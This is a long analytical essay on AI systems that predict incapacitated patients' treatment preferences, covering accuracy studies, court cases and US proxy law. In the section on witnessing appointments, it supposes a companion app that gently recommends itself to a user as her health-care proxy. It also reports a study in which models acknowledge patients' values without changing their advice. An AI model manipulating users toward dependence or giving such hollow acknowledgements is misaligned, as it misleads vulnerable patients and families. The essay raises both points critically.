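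The lead of under three points is hard to interpret because the comparison was with published figures for human proxies, and relatives' scores vary far more than that from one set of questions to the next. The 70.6% score also depends on how the Swiss respondents' answers were divided. It would be good if they had split evenly, but if 70% of them had given the same answer, always predicting that answer would have scored almost as well.

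Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on 50 synthetic patients generated from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions, choosing between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 predicted 20 of each patient's answers after seeing the other 28. It was right 70.5% of the time, or 69.9% when the researchers picked the 28 at random. Its accuracy was 53% with only five answers, little better than chance, and 64% with ten. It did best when the two treatments were very different, but families would need the least help with those choices.

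*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a follow-up by the same team presented in May 2026, generated 605 synthetic patients from a study of kidney transplants. Each patient made six choices between two kidneys, which differed in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would wait. GPT-4 predicted a patient's choice correctly 75.5% of the time when given one earlier choice, 78.2% when given three, and 80.0% when given five. Most of this accuracy presumably came from information about what most people want in a kidney. It cannot have come from information about the individual, because GPT-4 was nearly as accurate when given a single choice.

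Synthetic patients are easier to study than real ones, but their choices come from a statistical formula, so they never misread a question or change their minds because a friend has died. Neither study measured how well relatives would have done on the same questions.

Language models may not be the best tool for predicting a patient's choice. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested them on a moral choice, which of two patients should receive a kidney. Giving the models 20 examples of a person's earlier decisions barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82% accuracy, or 76% in a version that allowed for indecision. The examples therefore contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it. Newer models might use it better, but a developer should at least try the simpler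 method first.

ACPAgent, the Singapore prototype, matched participants' own first choices 75% of the time, and this is the comparable figure rather than the better-known 86.7%. Sim and colleagues published every decision, so readers can sort the errors by type. ACPAgent erred more often towards treatment, recommending resuscitation in 13 of the 43 cases (30%) where participants refused it. But it also advised against resuscitation in 6 of the 32 cases (19%) where they wanted it, and following that advice would have meant letting them die.

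Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether four models changed their advice when a patient stated her values. Each model was given two cases, one of cancer and one of chest discomfort, with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements, for example that quality of life mattered more to the patient than its length. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was from 1 to 5. Their output acknowledged the patient's values in every trial with a statement, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, out of a possible 4. When a statement clearly favoured more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's rating always moved in that direction, but Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5% of the time.

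A family could easily take the acknowledgement as proof that the system had taken the patient's values into account. Asking GPT-5.2 to list those values before reasoning slightly reduced their effect. Making it score each option against them seemed to help a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Still, Basu's study is a pilot with two cases and one run of each condition, and nobody has checked the models' ratings against doctors' judgement. A small shift may also be correct, since a patient with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever she values. It is more troubling that the models differed when the patient had stated no preference. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. An unrepresented patient who left no record of their wishes might get more or less treatment depending on which model the hospital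 had bought.

### Twelve patients and their proxies

In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues reported the most direct comparison of an AI system with human proxies, though it was also one of the smallest, with 12 pairs of patients and proxies. According to an online summary of the study, the system correctly predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices, while the proxies correctly predicted 55.0% on their own and 61.7% with the system's help.

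The researchers trained the system on dilemmas, questions that make a person give up one thing she values to keep another. Ms P would say she values her independence, a long life and her children's peace of mind, but choosing between two more years in a nursing home and one more year in her own flat shows whether she would give up independence or a longer life first. By changing the number of years, a system can find roughly where her answer changes. It can then apply that trade-off to an illness that none of the dilemmas mentioned.

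The comparison is a little unequal because the system has the patient's answers to the dilemmas, while a relative normally has only memories, most of them about other things. A useful test would include a proxy who had read the answers but had not seen any prediction. If she did as well as the system, its accuracy would be due to the answers, and the family would not need the system to interpret them.

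There were probably 60 choices, five for each patient, because 60 is the smallest number that divides equally among 12 pairs and can produce all three percentages. If so, the system was right 49 times, the unaided proxies 33 times and the assisted proxies 37 times.

Treating the 60 choices as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about 70% to 89% for the system, 42% to 67% for unaided proxies and 49% to 73% for assisted ones. The real uncertainty is greater because the choices are not independent. For example, a husband who wrongly believes that his wife would refuse everything can get all five of her choices wrong.

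The system predicted 16 more choices correctly than the unaided proxies did. No pair can account for more than five of those, so at least four of the 12 pairs must have contributed, which is decent evidence that the system did better with these particular people. The proxies' improvement from 33 to 37 is much weaker evidence, because a single proxy going from one correct answer to five would explain all of it.

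Twelve pairs are also too few to show how the system would do elsewhere. These proxies scored well below the usual 68%, perhaps because the questions were hard or because the proxies knew the patients less well than most relatives do. The system's lead over typical relatives might be half as large. A comparison with a rule based on the most popular answer would also be useful, because a rule of that kind came within three choices of ACPAgent.

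### What the assisted score means for advice

Proxies who had the AI system's help predicted only 37 of 60 choices correctly, while the system itself predicted 49. The help closed only a quarter of the gap between unassisted proxies and the system. If all three scores cover the same choices, the system was right and the assisted proxy wrong in at least 12 of them. This is a problem for people who think AI should only advise, because they expect a proxy with good evidence to decide better.

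The result also conflicts with the expectation of some critics of AI, including Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues and Starke and Jox, that families and doctors would treat a prediction as if it were binding. Proxies who had done that would have been right 81.7% of the time. The proxies in this small group kept their independence and were less accurate as a result.

We can't tell from the totals whether the proxies used that independence well. They might have caught all 11 of the system's mistakes while rejecting many correct predictions, or they might have caught none. A larger trial should count separately how often proxies reject wrong predictions and how often they reject correct ones.

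The proxies could have resisted for any of several reasons. They may have had no grounds for trusting the system, in which case a hospital could let a husband watch it answer ten practice questions about his wife and compare its answers with what she had said. They may have thought they knew the patient's wishes better than the system did. Or they may have known what the patient would choose and wanted something else for her, as many of Nicholas's respondents did. Showing the system's track record would help with the first problem and perhaps the second, but not the third.

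There are still other reasons to leave the decision with a person. A son can explain his decision to his sister even if he predicts poorly, and many patients want their family to decide. But if a larger trial gave the same result, leaving the decision with a person would mean getting one more choice in five wrong, which is the difference between 49 and 37. Supporters of AI advice would have to argue that accountability justifies those extra errors, or find a way of giving advice that proxies use.

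This trade-off does not arise for an unrepresented patient, but such a patient will rarely have answered dilemmas either. The 81.7% figure comes from people who did, so it cannot be applied to someone the hospital knows only from his medical record.

### Predictions that nobody can check

Each of these accuracy tests compares predictions with answers the researchers already have from real or synthetic people. Earp and colleagues explain that researchers cannot test predictions for incapacitated patients this way. There may be no record of what the patient wanted, and she cannot confirm the prediction unless she recovers. Moin warned that even then, her illness may have changed what she wants.

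The remaining evidence is also biased, because patients who are wrongly left untreated usually die and cannot report the mistake. In the example of 100 patients, some of the 16 who received unwanted treatment could recover and complain, but the 4 who were denied treatment they wanted probably could not. A hospital that checked its tool by interviewing survivors would therefore hear mostly about unwanted treatment, and might conclude that it should withhold treatment more often.

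Earp and colleagues propose a better, though imperfect, test. Researchers would study people who are close to losing capacity and predict their choices using only earlier data. They would then compare the predictions with what those people say shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after recovering it. People in the early stages of dementia would be obvious candidates for the first comparison.

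Even then, a patient's preferences may change. If almost a third of preferences about life-sustaining treatment change within about two years, as Fagerlin and Schneider's evidence suggests, a system with a perfect record of what a patient wanted two years ago would match her present wishes only about 70% of the time, roughly as often as a relative's guess. The comparison is loose because the studies used different questions, but it suggests that no predictor working from old records will come close to 100%, and that a high score from a test completed in one afternoon will not last. This applies to ACPAgent, which participants trained and judged in the same workshop.

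The interview study that Earp and colleagues cite in support of the P4 reached about 85% accuracy, close to how reliably people repeat their own answers after two weeks. But years may pass between a conversation with a P4 and a stroke. The system may then present outdated values as current, which Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error. He suggests dating each statement and asking people to update their consent. People can't do this after they lose capacity, so from then on the system can only report how old its evidence is.

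### Accuracy across ethnic and social groups

*I Wish I Knew* cites research showing that human proxies' accuracy did not vary significantly with the demographic characteristics of patients or proxies. However, in one study of African-American dialysis patients and their proxies, the two agreed about the goals of end-of-life care only 35% of the time, and 60% of the proxies were unsure how the patient would feel about continuing life-sustaining treatment. This does not prove that these proxies know less than others, because the researchers asked about general goals, which may be harder to match than a yes or no about one treatment.

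Much less is known about AI systems. A predictor built from Swiss survey data may not suit a Somali family in Minneapolis, and the 15 people who tried ACPAgent in Singapore were too few to divide into groups. A system can have high overall accuracy and still fail a smaller group badly. If it is right for 85% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the total, but for only 35% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 80%. Some of the proxies Howard and colleagues interviewed worried that predictors might be biased against minority groups.

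Hospital records could make the problem worse. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. Ahmad attributes this partly to cultural differences in preferences and partly to long-standing mistrust. A model trained on those orders would learn to predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation. It could not tell whether patients had no order because they wanted resuscitation or because no one had discussed it with them.

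Correcting the system so that it recommends such orders at the same rate for every group could override genuine differences, as Ahmad points out, and some patients would then die because the developer wanted the totals to match. Equalising error rates is a better aim, but it requires knowing what people in each group actually want. Treatment orders are a poor guide to that. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in several hospitals in which the orders in the medical record matched patients' stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. A model that reproduced those orders perfectly could still be wrong about most of the patients.

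The alternative is to ask enough people directly. If a system's true accuracy is about 80%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 people, each answering one question. A hospital that served five large ethnic communities would need about 1,250 volunteers to measure accuracy that precisely in each. It would need more to measure wrongful treatment and wrongful denial separately, and still more if few people in one of those communities would refuse the treatment.

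## People with no settled past preferences to follow

An accuracy test needs a right answer. For Ms P, that is in principle what she would say about dialysis if she could think clearly for an hour. Other patients have no such answer. A man with a profound intellectual disability may never have been able to form a view about chemotherapy. A child has not yet formed settled views. A woman with dementia may once have had firm views that have little to do with how she lives now. More data about their pasts would not solve the problem in any of these cases.

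### A man who never had capacity

In April 1976, doctors found that Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old living in a Massachusetts state institution, had leukaemia. He had a mental age of under three, communicated by gestures and grunts, and could not tell staff whether he was in pain. Chemotherapy offered a 30% to 40% chance of remission, probably for two to 13 months, but would make him very ill for weeks. Without it, he would probably die painlessly within weeks or months. Most people who can choose accept the chemotherapy.

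*Medical Decisionmaking for Incompetent Persons* (Dunphy and Cross, 1987) reprints part of the Saikewicz hearing. The judge first said he was inclined to order treatment. The doctors then explained that Saikewicz flailed at anyone who approached him in hospital, that staff would have to restrain him, and that restraint would increase the risk of pneumonia. The judge changed his mind and ordered that Saikewicz not be given chemotherapy. Saikewicz died without pain that September.

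The state's highest court approved the decision. Justice Liacos (1977), in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, applied substituted judgment to a man who had never been able to make such decisions for himself. He wrote that the decision should be the one Saikewicz would make if he were competent, but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". The judge therefore had to imagine what Saikewicz would choose if he fully understood his situation, including the fact that he would not understand the treatment once it began. Liacos traced the method to an 1816 English case in which a court made a gift from an incapacitated man's estate, acting on the motives he would have had.

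In the same opinion, Liacos raised an early objection to population prediction. He accepted that what most people choose is often useful evidence, as it had been for Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state, because anyone with her brain damage would be in the same position. But people who accept chemotherapy know why they are suffering, and Saikewicz would not. A fair survey question would be whether people would agree to something unfamiliar and painful, in a strange place, perhaps under restraint, for a benefit they could not understand. A P3 built from ordinary survey questions would have recommended chemotherapy for him, using figures that were correct for other people but not for people like him.

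Critics call this use of substituted judgment a fiction. If we imagine a man without a disability he has had all his life, we have no evidence of whether he would have been cautious, devout or determined to live however much he suffered, so whoever imagines him supplies the values. Saikewicz's court-appointed representative had argued that leaving him untreated would be in his best interests, and the decision is easier to defend on that ground.

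The fiction can also be used to justify much worse decisions. *Tipping the Scales* (2016) describes Brandon, a profoundly disabled man whose vomiting had become life-threatening. A Massachusetts court authorised electric shocks to change his behaviour, reasoning that he would have approved if competent. New York's highest court refused to reason this way. According to Casebriefs' *In re Storar*, it held that a guardian could not refuse life-saving treatment for John Storar, who was dying of cancer, but allowed a refusal for another patient who had stated his wishes while competent.

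Dunphy, a probate judge, and Cross, a court official, defend the Massachusetts approach because it makes judges ask about the individual instead of deferring to doctors. The hearing supports their view, since facts about Saikewicz himself changed the result. But a judge applying the best interests standard could have asked the same questions without claiming to know what he would have chosen. A language model would make it more tempting to pretend to know his choice, because it could write equally persuasive accounts of why he would have refused chemotherapy and why he would have accepted it, and nothing in his life would contradict either.

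In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) reject predicting the preferences of children who will never have capacity, because nobody could check the prediction and there would be no future autonomy to respect. They would base decisions on the child's best interests, giving some weight to what the child wants now.

### Children and the adults they may become

Wilkinson and colleagues consider a paediatric version of the P4 for children, most of whom will gain capacity if they live. Their main example is Hannah, who is 12. Treatment for leukaemia damaged her heart, and without a transplant she will probably die within months. She knows this, refuses the transplant and wants to go home. The example draws on a real patient, Hannah Jones, who later changed her mind, had the transplant and said at 18 that she was glad she had.

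A predictor could try to determine what the adult Hannah would choose if she could travel back and make the decision herself, or whether she will be glad of the decision that others made. Evidence from former patients mostly answers the second question. The two answers may differ because the treatment, or going without it, helps shape the adult she becomes.

Suppose 90% of teenagers who have a certain operation are later glad they had it, and 90% of those who don't have it are later glad they didn't. A predictor could be right about nearly all of them and still give no reason to choose either option. In other cases, most people may regret whichever option they took. Hannah might have gone on opposing the transplant if her doctors had forced it on her. Being free to refuse may have helped her change her mind. Where refusal means death, only the children who had the treatment grow up to give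 an opinion.

Wilkinson and colleagues also deny that the adult Hannah has any authority over the child. A woman who writes an advance directive is making decisions about her own future, whereas the adult Hannah does not exist yet and never will if doctors accept the child's refusal. Her predicted views can therefore be evidence about what is good for Hannah, but they cannot count as her decision.

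Accuracy is harder to value in Hannah's case. A P4 that was right 80% of the time would improve on an adult patient's relatives, who are trying to make the same prediction. But Hannah's parents and doctors are trying to judge what is best for her, and nobody knows whether an 80% accurate forecast of her adult opinion is a better guide than their judgement. Somebody would also have to choose the age at which to predict her opinion, since it may differ at 18, at 40 and near the end of her life. She may even be glad of a bad decision, for example if she grows up to believe that most vaccines are harmful.

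If Hannah already has the capacity to decide, the case for overruling her is weaker still. Adults may refuse treatment even when everyone expects them to regret it, and Wilkinson and colleagues say that a mature teenager arguably has the same right to be wrong. They leave open whether the law should give her less freedom than an adult. They see less of a problem with showing her the prediction and discussing it. But a frightened 12-year-old may find it hard to dispute a software prediction that she will change her mind.

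### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a 55-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. *Losing persons* quotes his description of her as "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin imagined that Margo, while she was well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she then caught pneumonia, her doctors would face the same choice about antibiotics as those treating the woman who once prized her intellect and now enjoys gardening.

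Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, bases autonomy on the ability to run a life by one's own convictions. He thinks the fact that people usually know their own interests best does not fully explain why we respect choices that harm the person making them, because we also let people smoke when they themselves believe they should stop. On his account, someone with severe dementia has lost the ability to live by her convictions, so her present wishes cannot cancel her earlier decision, although others must still act in her interests.

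*On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* explains a distinction that Dworkin added in his later work, between experiential interests in having pleasant experiences and critical interests in leading a life that is good by one's own standards. Antibiotics would serve Margo's experiential interests, but on Dworkin's view they would also prolong a life she had wanted to end differently.

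He applies the same reasoning to money, with the example of a man who directs that his property go to charity instead of paying for his care. Likewise, if the English widower had insisted on keeping the house for his grandchildren, he would have to live in a cheaper room because of a promise he no longer remembers.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard such directives for patients who can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that healthy people tend to overestimate how unhappy illness or disability will make them. Many patients adapt, and many forget the values that led them to sign a directive. She would have doctors and families examine how each option would affect the patient now and reject those that would cause pain or distress.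 Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, replies in Dworkin's terms that patients like Margo may still have critical interests as well as experiential ones.

A model trained only on data about the earlier Margo would recommend withholding the antibiotics, which is probably what she would have chosen. Earp and colleagues designed the P4 to infer the preferences a patient had when she was last autonomous, though they accept that her current attitudes may deserve weight in their own right. A perfectly accurate P4 would therefore give the answer Dworkin defends, unless someone deliberately made the present Margo part of the decision.

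A developer could account for Margo as she is now by including her carers' notes and giving recent entries more weight, which looks like a sensible precaution against outdated information. The system might then recommend antibiotics, in line with Dresser's view. Margo's life would depend on this weighting, which the developer may have regarded as purely technical.

It would be more useful to find out *why* she signed, and searching her letters could help her family do that. She may have been afraid of being miserable. If so, her fear proved mistaken, and she might have accepted antibiotics had she known how content she would be. But if she would have found this contentment degrading, she made no such mistake, and Dworkin and Dresser would still disagree. Dworkin concedes that many of his conclusions would fail if severe dementia turned her into a different person.

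### Illness that comes and goes

Dworkin also imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while he has capacity, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. If the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also left him temporarily deranged, Dworkin thinks they should withhold it. This conclusion is hard to act on, because if the doctors were wrong about his mental state, they would be letting a man die who had competently asked to live.

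Psychosis and mania raise the same problem less dramatically, but often repeatedly. Prediction suits these illnesses better than dementia in one way: a woman with bipolar disorder will usually recover from an episode, so she can correct the system's mistakes before the next one. But if she writes hundreds of messages when she is manic and few when she is well, a system trained on all of them may mostly learn what she wants when she is ill. Leaving out the manic messages would require someone to work out when each episode began and ended, and she might dispute the dates.

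Justice Abrams (1983) held in Massachusetts that patients admitted compulsorily can still be competent to make treatment decisions, and that a judge must decide whether they are. A prediction of a patient's preferences should play no part until somebody has established that she cannot decide for herself. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* argues that, for patients in general, an inferred preference must not replace a person's own account when she can take part in the decision.

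Suppose the patient does lack capacity, and she now refuses an antipsychotic drug that she accepted when she was well. Her refusal still matters. It may be a sign that her capacity is returning, in which case someone should assess her again. Forcing treatment on her also does harm. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that even a beneficial treatment may not be worth giving if it requires repeated restraint, while a quick treatment with no lasting ill effects is easier to justify. Saikewicz's doctors made a similar point about chemotherapy. Nobody can tell from what a patient said when she was calm how frightened she will be when nurses hold her down, so an AI proxy that consulted only her earlier views would leave out one of the main harms.

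### Prediction within best interests

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose that proxies also use preference predictors when they have to fall back on best interests. They respond to the objection that predictors rely on impersonal information by arguing that predictors could be valuable even if an implausibly strong version of that objection were true. Predictors could make best-interests decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, which matters because such decisions are common in intensive care.

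Weissglass and colleagues call this use a "safe harbour", a relatively uncontroversial setting in which developers could improve the tools and answer technical questions about them. It should be less contested than claiming to know what Ms P herself would choose, for which statistics about other people are a doubtful basis. If the question is instead what a reasonable person would want, a good survey is better evidence than the opinions of three doctors on a committee. For an unrepresented patient in intensive care, using such a survey could stop the decision from depending on who is on duty.

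A survey shows what people prefer, but someone must still decide what counts as an interest and how much each one matters. In Saikewicz's case, a 35% chance of about seven and a half extra months meant an average gain of roughly 11 weeks of life. His doctors expected an initial hospital stay of four or five weeks. Leaving aside later treatment and the risk that chemotherapy would kill him, treatment was worthwhile only if each of those weeks of fear and restraint cancelled out the benefit of fewer than about two and a half ordinary weeks. Software can do this calculation, but it cannot learn from his medical record how many ordinary weeks each hospital week would cancel out for him, and a survey of people who would understand their treatment would give the wrong number.

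*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* is more optimistic. It observes that doctors often balance many factors in a subjective and opaque way when they judge whether treatment is worth giving, and suggests that AI could do so more consistently. That would be an improvement if the system gave each factor the right weight, and if the weights were explicit, outsiders could at least criticise them. But if the weights undervalued the lives of disabled people, the system would repeat the mistake for every such patient, whereas doctors who disagreed with one another might argue about it.

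The promised gain in accuracy is also harder to test here than it is for substituted judgment. No volunteer can supply the right answer about what is best for a man who cannot speak, so researchers have only other people's judgements, which the tool is supposed to improve. Developers could use a safe harbour to learn how well their systems predict what most people want. Applying that result to someone like Saikewicz would require a person who knew him to say how he differed from most people, as his doctors did when they told the judge he would have to be restrained.

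## What the law of powers of attorney and guardianship asks of a proxy

US law distinguishes appointing an AI system from appointing a trusted sister, though the argument from consent treats them as much alike. Under the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model statute, an agent or default surrogate must be an "individual", meaning an adult or an emancipated minor. A guardian need only be a "person", which also covers businesses, nonprofit organisations, government agencies and other legal entities. An AI system is neither an individual nor a person under these definitions. The company that runs it is a person but not an individual, so a court could conceivably appoint the company as Ms P's guardian, but she could not appoint it as her agent.

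Delaware adopted the Act in September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware Senate Bill 309* (2024), and Utah followed in 2025. Oklahoma passed its version in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Ceremonial Signing Recognizes New Protections for Healthcare Decision-Making* (2026). A bill to adopt the Act failed in Hawaii in 2026. Colorado's commission on uniform laws took the Act off the year's agenda, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2025), at a meeting where the drafters' representative raised concerns about changes the state bar wanted to the rules on default surrogates. States outside the Act have their own laws, and WHA's *Governor Evers Signs Next-of-Kin Legislation* (2026), on a Wisconsin law signed that March, cites an American Bar Association count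 of at least 46 states that let relatives decide.

The Act leaves most of guardianship to other state law. The guardian's column in the table below therefore relies mainly on Michigan's rules, which the Michigan Supreme Court explained in *In Re Guardianship of Mary Ann Malloy* (2024).

| | Agent | Default surrogate | Guardian | AI proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may hold the role | An individual whom the patient chooses | An individual from a ranked list | An individual or organisation that a court finds suitable | Ineligible for all three roles |
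| How authority begins | Signed appointment, then a finding of incapacity | Finding of incapacity, with no agent or guardian available | Court order | No legal route of its own |
| Limits | Needs express authority for psychiatric admission and many long nursing-home stays | The same, and cannot do what a guardian could not do without a court's permission | Has only the powers the court grants | Whatever its operator builds in |
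| Duties | Loyalty and care; known wishes first, then best interests | The same | Loyalty and care; best interests | None of its own |
| Delegation | No general power in the Act's list | No general power in the Act's list | Up to 180 days, with notice to the court | Developer may change the model |
| Objection by the patient | Can contest the finding of incapacity; can revoke unless found incapable of doing so | Can also disqualify the surrogate without having capacity | Can ask the court for a change | Depends on people noticing |
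| Liability | None for a good-faith effort to follow the duties | The same | Answers for employees as well as for own acts | Owns nothing, so a claim must reach a person or company |
| Removal | Court order | Court order, or the doctor turns to the next in line | Court replaces the guardian | Operator, or a court order against the operator |

### Recognising whom one appoints

Ms P would not need to understand dialysis to appoint her sister. The Act requires only that she recognise who her agent is and understand the general nature of their relationship. The drafters' comments describe a person who cannot follow the risks and benefits of treatments but knows she wants her adult child to decide about them.

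This low bar makes sense for a relative, because a person knows a great deal about her own daughter. It would be harder to justify for an AI system. A woman with early dementia may recognise the name and voice of the chatbot she talks to every evening but not know that the developer replaced the model behind it last month. She may also believe the chatbot is a friend, when legally she is a customer.

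Under Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, an adult witness must sign the document appointing an agent and must reasonably believe that the patient is acting voluntarily and knowingly. The witness can attend in person, by live video or, in some circumstances, by telephone, but cannot be the agent or the agent's spouse or partner. The uniform Act also makes it unlawful to coerce or trick anyone into making a directive. Its drafters left out "undue influence", a vaguer form of pressure, because they thought the concept too subjective and because critics say it invites attacks on people in unconventional relationships. That choice protects an elderly man who appoints a new partner his children dislike. If AI proxies became eligible, it would also protect the appointment of a companion app that had gently recommended itself to its user for two years without lying.

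An agent's power to make decisions starts only when a court or a qualified clinician finds that the patient lacks capacity. The clinician must examine her when making this finding and cannot be her proxy or her relative. An AI system acting as her proxy therefore could not decide for itself that its authority had begun.

Default surrogates need no appointment. The Act's list starts with anyone the patient has named informally, then moves to her partner and relatives, and ends with any adult who has shown "special care and concern" for her and knows her values. Her AI companion might come close to that last description if the Act did not require an adult. A doctor may also ask anyone claiming the role to declare the facts behind the claim under penalty of perjury, but that penalty would not deter software.

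If Ms P's children disagree, the Act requires her doctor to follow the majority of those who have given their views and seem to be complying with the Act. If the children are evenly divided, the doctor must make a reasonable effort to reach any who have not given their views, and after that other state law applies. A prediction does not count as a vote, but if it broke a tie by changing one child's mind, the law would treat the result as the family's decision.

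### The agent's duties

An agent or default surrogate owes the patient a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act carefully and loyally for her benefit. The proxy must follow the directions in the patient's directive, along with her other goals and wishes "to the extent known or reasonably ascertainable". The proxy may choose based on her best interests only when those directions, goals and wishes don't settle the matter.

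As AI improves, more of a person's wishes could count as "reasonably ascertainable". If Mr D had given permission for a search tool to look through his writing, and it could find in a minute everything he ever wrote about life support, his wife might struggle to argue that she could not reasonably have found out about his remark to his brother. The Act does not settle whether she must also look at a P3's estimate of what similar men would choose, or whether she may treat that estimate as one of his wishes.

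When the proxy must fall back on the patient's best interests, the Act requires the proxy to give "primary consideration" to what the patient is communicating now, in words or otherwise. The comments mention a patient who shows pain during a treatment or pleasure in an activity. Saikewicz's flailing would have counted heavily under this rule. A system that worked only from old records could not carry out this duty, because those records would not show the flailing. It would need a nurse's current notes or a camera, and someone would have to judge what the movement meant.

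A proxy cannot use some powers, such as consenting to a psychiatric admission, unless the patient has expressly granted them. The Act also protects people with long-term disabilities who routinely use a ventilator or feeding tube. A proxy cannot normally stop such treatment unless the patient has expressly instructed it, or unless she has both suffered a major decline from which she is not expected to recover and done nothing to suggest that she wants the treatment to continue. If a model learned from other people's answers that most would refuse a ventilator, it could easily misjudge what these patients want.

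Oklahoma goes further and bars anyone from withholding food and liquids needed to sustain life unless the patient's directive specifically says to, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Roe Praises Signing of Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026). If Mr D lived there after July 2027 and had no directive, even a perfect prediction that he would refuse the feeding tube would not allow anyone to withhold it.

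One of these rules shows how hard they can be to program. The Act's text bars an agent without express authority from placing someone in a nursing home for more than about 100 days if any of these is true: another arrangement is feasible, she objects, or she is not terminally ill. The official comment describes a much narrower rule, under which all three must be true. If a woman does not object, is not terminally ill and has nowhere else to go, the text bars her agent from placing her in the home for that long, but the comment allows it. A daughter could ask a lawyer or a judge which reading is right, whereas a developer would have to choose one in advance for everybody.

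### When the patient says no

A patient can object to the finding that she lacks capacity by telling her doctor, by writing, or by any other act that makes her objection clear. Her proxy's authority then stops, and resumes only if a court or a second qualified clinician confirms the finding, although doctors need not wait in an emergency. If someone wants to use the finding to withhold life-sustaining treatment that she is asking for, a second clinician is not enough, and the case normally has to go to court. The drafters did not want anyone to lose such treatment against her present wishes unless a judge was involved. Suppose a P4 correctly predicted that the earlier Ms P would have refused dialysis. If she woke up confused and begged for it, the prediction alone could not override her request.

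Patients have even more power over default surrogates. A woman who cannot follow a conversation about treatment may still know that she does not want her brother to decide for her, and she can disqualify him with a word or a gesture, whether or not she has capacity. She has less power over an agent she appointed earlier. She can dismiss the agent by any act that clearly shows she means to, but not after a court or clinician has properly found that she lacks the capacity to do so.

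A patient can use these rights only if she knows she has a proxy and somebody notices when she objects. A nurse can see that a patient turns her face to the wall whenever her brother comes in. If the proxy were an AI running on a hospital server, the patient might not know it existed, and so could not object to it. The Act deals with a similar problem by requiring the doctor, where possible, to tell the patient who her proxy is and what the proxy has decided before carrying out the decision, though few doctors would want to tell a frightened patient that her proxy was a program.

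### An instruction to follow the system

A patient might get most of what she wanted from an AI proxy without appointing one. Utah allows a health-care instruction to cover "how a health care decision will be made and communicated". Suppose Ms P lives there, appoints her daughter as agent, and writes that her daughter must follow whatever a named system recommends about life support. The appointment is valid because the daughter is an individual, and she must follow her mother's directions, including the one to follow the system's recommendations.

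Whether a court would enforce this is uncertain. The daughter must honour her mother's other known wishes as well as the directive, and the two could conflict. For example, the system might recommend refusing dialysis a month after her mother had said she would try anything. The daughter also has a duty of care, which is hard to reconcile with carrying out a recommendation she has good reason to think mistaken. A court might treat the clause as a strong preference that she consult the system. It might also conclude that a clause written about one version of the software did not cover the next.

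The same device could be more useful to someone with nobody to appoint, such as the 62-year-old woman in the Singapore study who trusted no one to decide for her. Doctors must generally follow a patient's own instructions even if she has no proxy, and the uniform Act lets her write instructions that take effect "if a specified condition arises". She could write that she refuses a ventilator if a particular system estimates, from her recorded answers, a 90% probability that she would refuse. One could read this as her own decision, with a test she chose, or as the appointment of an AI proxy under a different name. On the second reading, the condition should be a fact about her illness rather than the output of a decision-making system. The first reading respects her choice better, but a hospital facing an irreversible decision would probably ask a judge.

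The Act protects clinicians who act in good faith on a decision by "another person" whom they reasonably believe to have authority. An AI system is not a person, and a doctor who has read the definition of an agent could hardly believe that it had authority. The hospital's lawyers would therefore have reason to be cautious about a doctor acting directly on an AI proxy's output, because the doctor would lack that protection. The doctor would still be protected when following the decision of a daughter who had relied on the same output.

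### Could a company hold the power and run the software?

The rules for money are different. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), an earlier model statute from the same body, covers property and finances. It defines an agent as a "person", which in the version enacted by the Colorado General Assembly (2009) includes corporations and limited liability companies. In the Wyoming Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2017), "agent" also includes a person to whom an agent delegates authority. If the widower had lived in Colorado, the Act's wording would have let him give a company power over his finances, and the company could have used an AI system to pay his bills.

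The company would be his legal agent, and the software would be its tool. The company would owe him the duties of an agent, and he, or someone acting for him, could sue it if the software emptied his account. Under the model Act, an agent can pass its authority to somebody else only if the power of attorney expressly allows it. The drafters had no reason in 2006 to decide whether letting software choose which investments to sell counts as passing on authority or only as using a tool.

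The Act's protections rely on the principal, or people around him, to watch what the agent does. According to an overview of the Act printed by the Maine Legislature, people who deal with an agent need not investigate it, because the law requires them to accept its authority. A buyer could therefore buy the widower's house from an AI-run company without asking how it had decided to sell. To balance this, the Act requires more explicit wording for powers that could use up someone's property, sets out the agent's duties and liabilities, and lists who can ask a court to review its conduct.

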